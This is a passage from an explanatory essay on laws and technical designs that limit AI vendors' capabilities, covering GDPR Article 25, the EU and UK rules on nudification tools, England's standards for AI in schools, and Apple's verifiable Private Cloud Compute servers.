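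Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, is broader but less definite. Companies must choose protective measures based on the risk, the cost and the available technology. By default, they may process only the data necessary for each purpose, which limits how much they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. An employer that doesn't need to know candidates' religion should therefore not have a field for it. The article binds the organisation that decides how to use the data, often the customer rather than the vendor, so it may affect the vendor only through what customers are willing to buy.

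Regulators do enforce Article 25. Ireland fined Meta €265 million for breaching it, in a case over the scraping of phone numbers. But the fine came more than three years after Facebook restricted the tool, and a company can often argue that it needs the data for a new purpose.

A regulator can be more specific once a company has broken the law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face data it had obtained without proper consent and the algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. Such an order does require a company to remove a capability, but it applies only to that company and only after a violation.

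### The 2026 rules on nudification tools

The EU's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. Nobody may sell a system intended for this. A system not intended for it is banned only if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it.

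This wording covers several of the layers at which a vendor can remove a capability, but it doesn't require the vendor to remove anything. In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union says providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. Acceptable safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and usage restrictions. They have to match the state of the art and demonstrably work, including against foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a line in the terms of service would hardly be enough.

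AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, asked lawmakers to impose liability only for systems without adequate safeguards and to avoid harming open-source development. The final law largely follows the first request. It addresses the second by letting regulators consider a system's release strategy when they judge how a provider should correct misuse. This is sensible because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the law may therefore require less of the providers whose safeguards are easiest to undo.

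The ban covers realistic pictures only if they reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. It therefore usually wouldn't cover an edit that puts a woman in a bikini, which many Grok users requested in January, however humiliating she finds it. Other laws may still apply.

Enforcement is also uneven. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The Belgian parliament had not yet scheduled a vote on the law that would give the likely regulator its powers.

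In Britain, it has been a crime since June 29, 2026 to make or supply something for use as a generator of intimate images. The maximum sentence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is three years in prison. The court asks whether a reasonable person would think the thing was for that use. Managers can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. Leaving image editing out of a product would give a vendor little to fear from this law, but a vendor that relied on a classifier would need good records of how well it worked.

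### England's standards for AI in schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out the features that AI products for English schools should have. The January 2026 update covers filtering, monitoring and privacy, and also newer subjects such as mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance, so they influence vendors mainly through what schools agree to buy.

Some of the demands sound like calls to remove a capability. Phillipson's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* said that AI must "encourage, not spoon feed", and that pupils should make a real effort before getting help. A vendor could meet this by building a product that offers hints but cannot return a full solution. If the product has a chat box, though, the limit depends on how the model behaves. A pupil can also open an ordinary chatbot on their phone.

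Other demands require more capability. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* that products should look for signs of distress and flag concerning behaviour to the school's safeguarding staff. A tool that stored nothing and looked for nothing would protect pupils' privacy better, but it might miss a child who mentioned self-harm. The vendor therefore has to build a form of surveillance for safeguarding, then rely on access controls and rules to keep the school from using it for discipline.

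### Software that outsiders can verify

Laws usually catch a vendor after it has restored a feature. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, tries to make such a change visible beforehand. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple designed the servers to discard each request after answering it, and left out the tools that staff would normally use to look inside a running machine. A user's phone checks the server as follows:

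1. Apple records a digital fingerprint of every software release in a public log, to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed.
2. It publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.
3. The server sends the phone a signed statement, backed by its security hardware, of which software it is running.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

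To start storing requests, Apple would have to log a new software release, because phones refuse to send requests to unlogged software. Researchers could then find the change. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. In 2025, Google announced a similar system, and Meta announced one for AI features in WhatsApp.

The log doesn't prevent a reversal, but it can expose one if researchers read each release and the security hardware is sound. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check, so it could in principle weaken the check through an update. A government could order such a change, as the fight over encrypted backups suggests, though a secret order would be harder to carry out unnoticed.

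The method also works better for some removals than for others. Researchers can read a program to find out whether it writes requests to a disk, but they can't tell whether a model can rank job candidates by reading its weights. For the interview assistant, a public log could prove that the server runs the approved software and keeps no transcripts. Researchers would still have to test the model to learn what it could do with a transcript while it had one.
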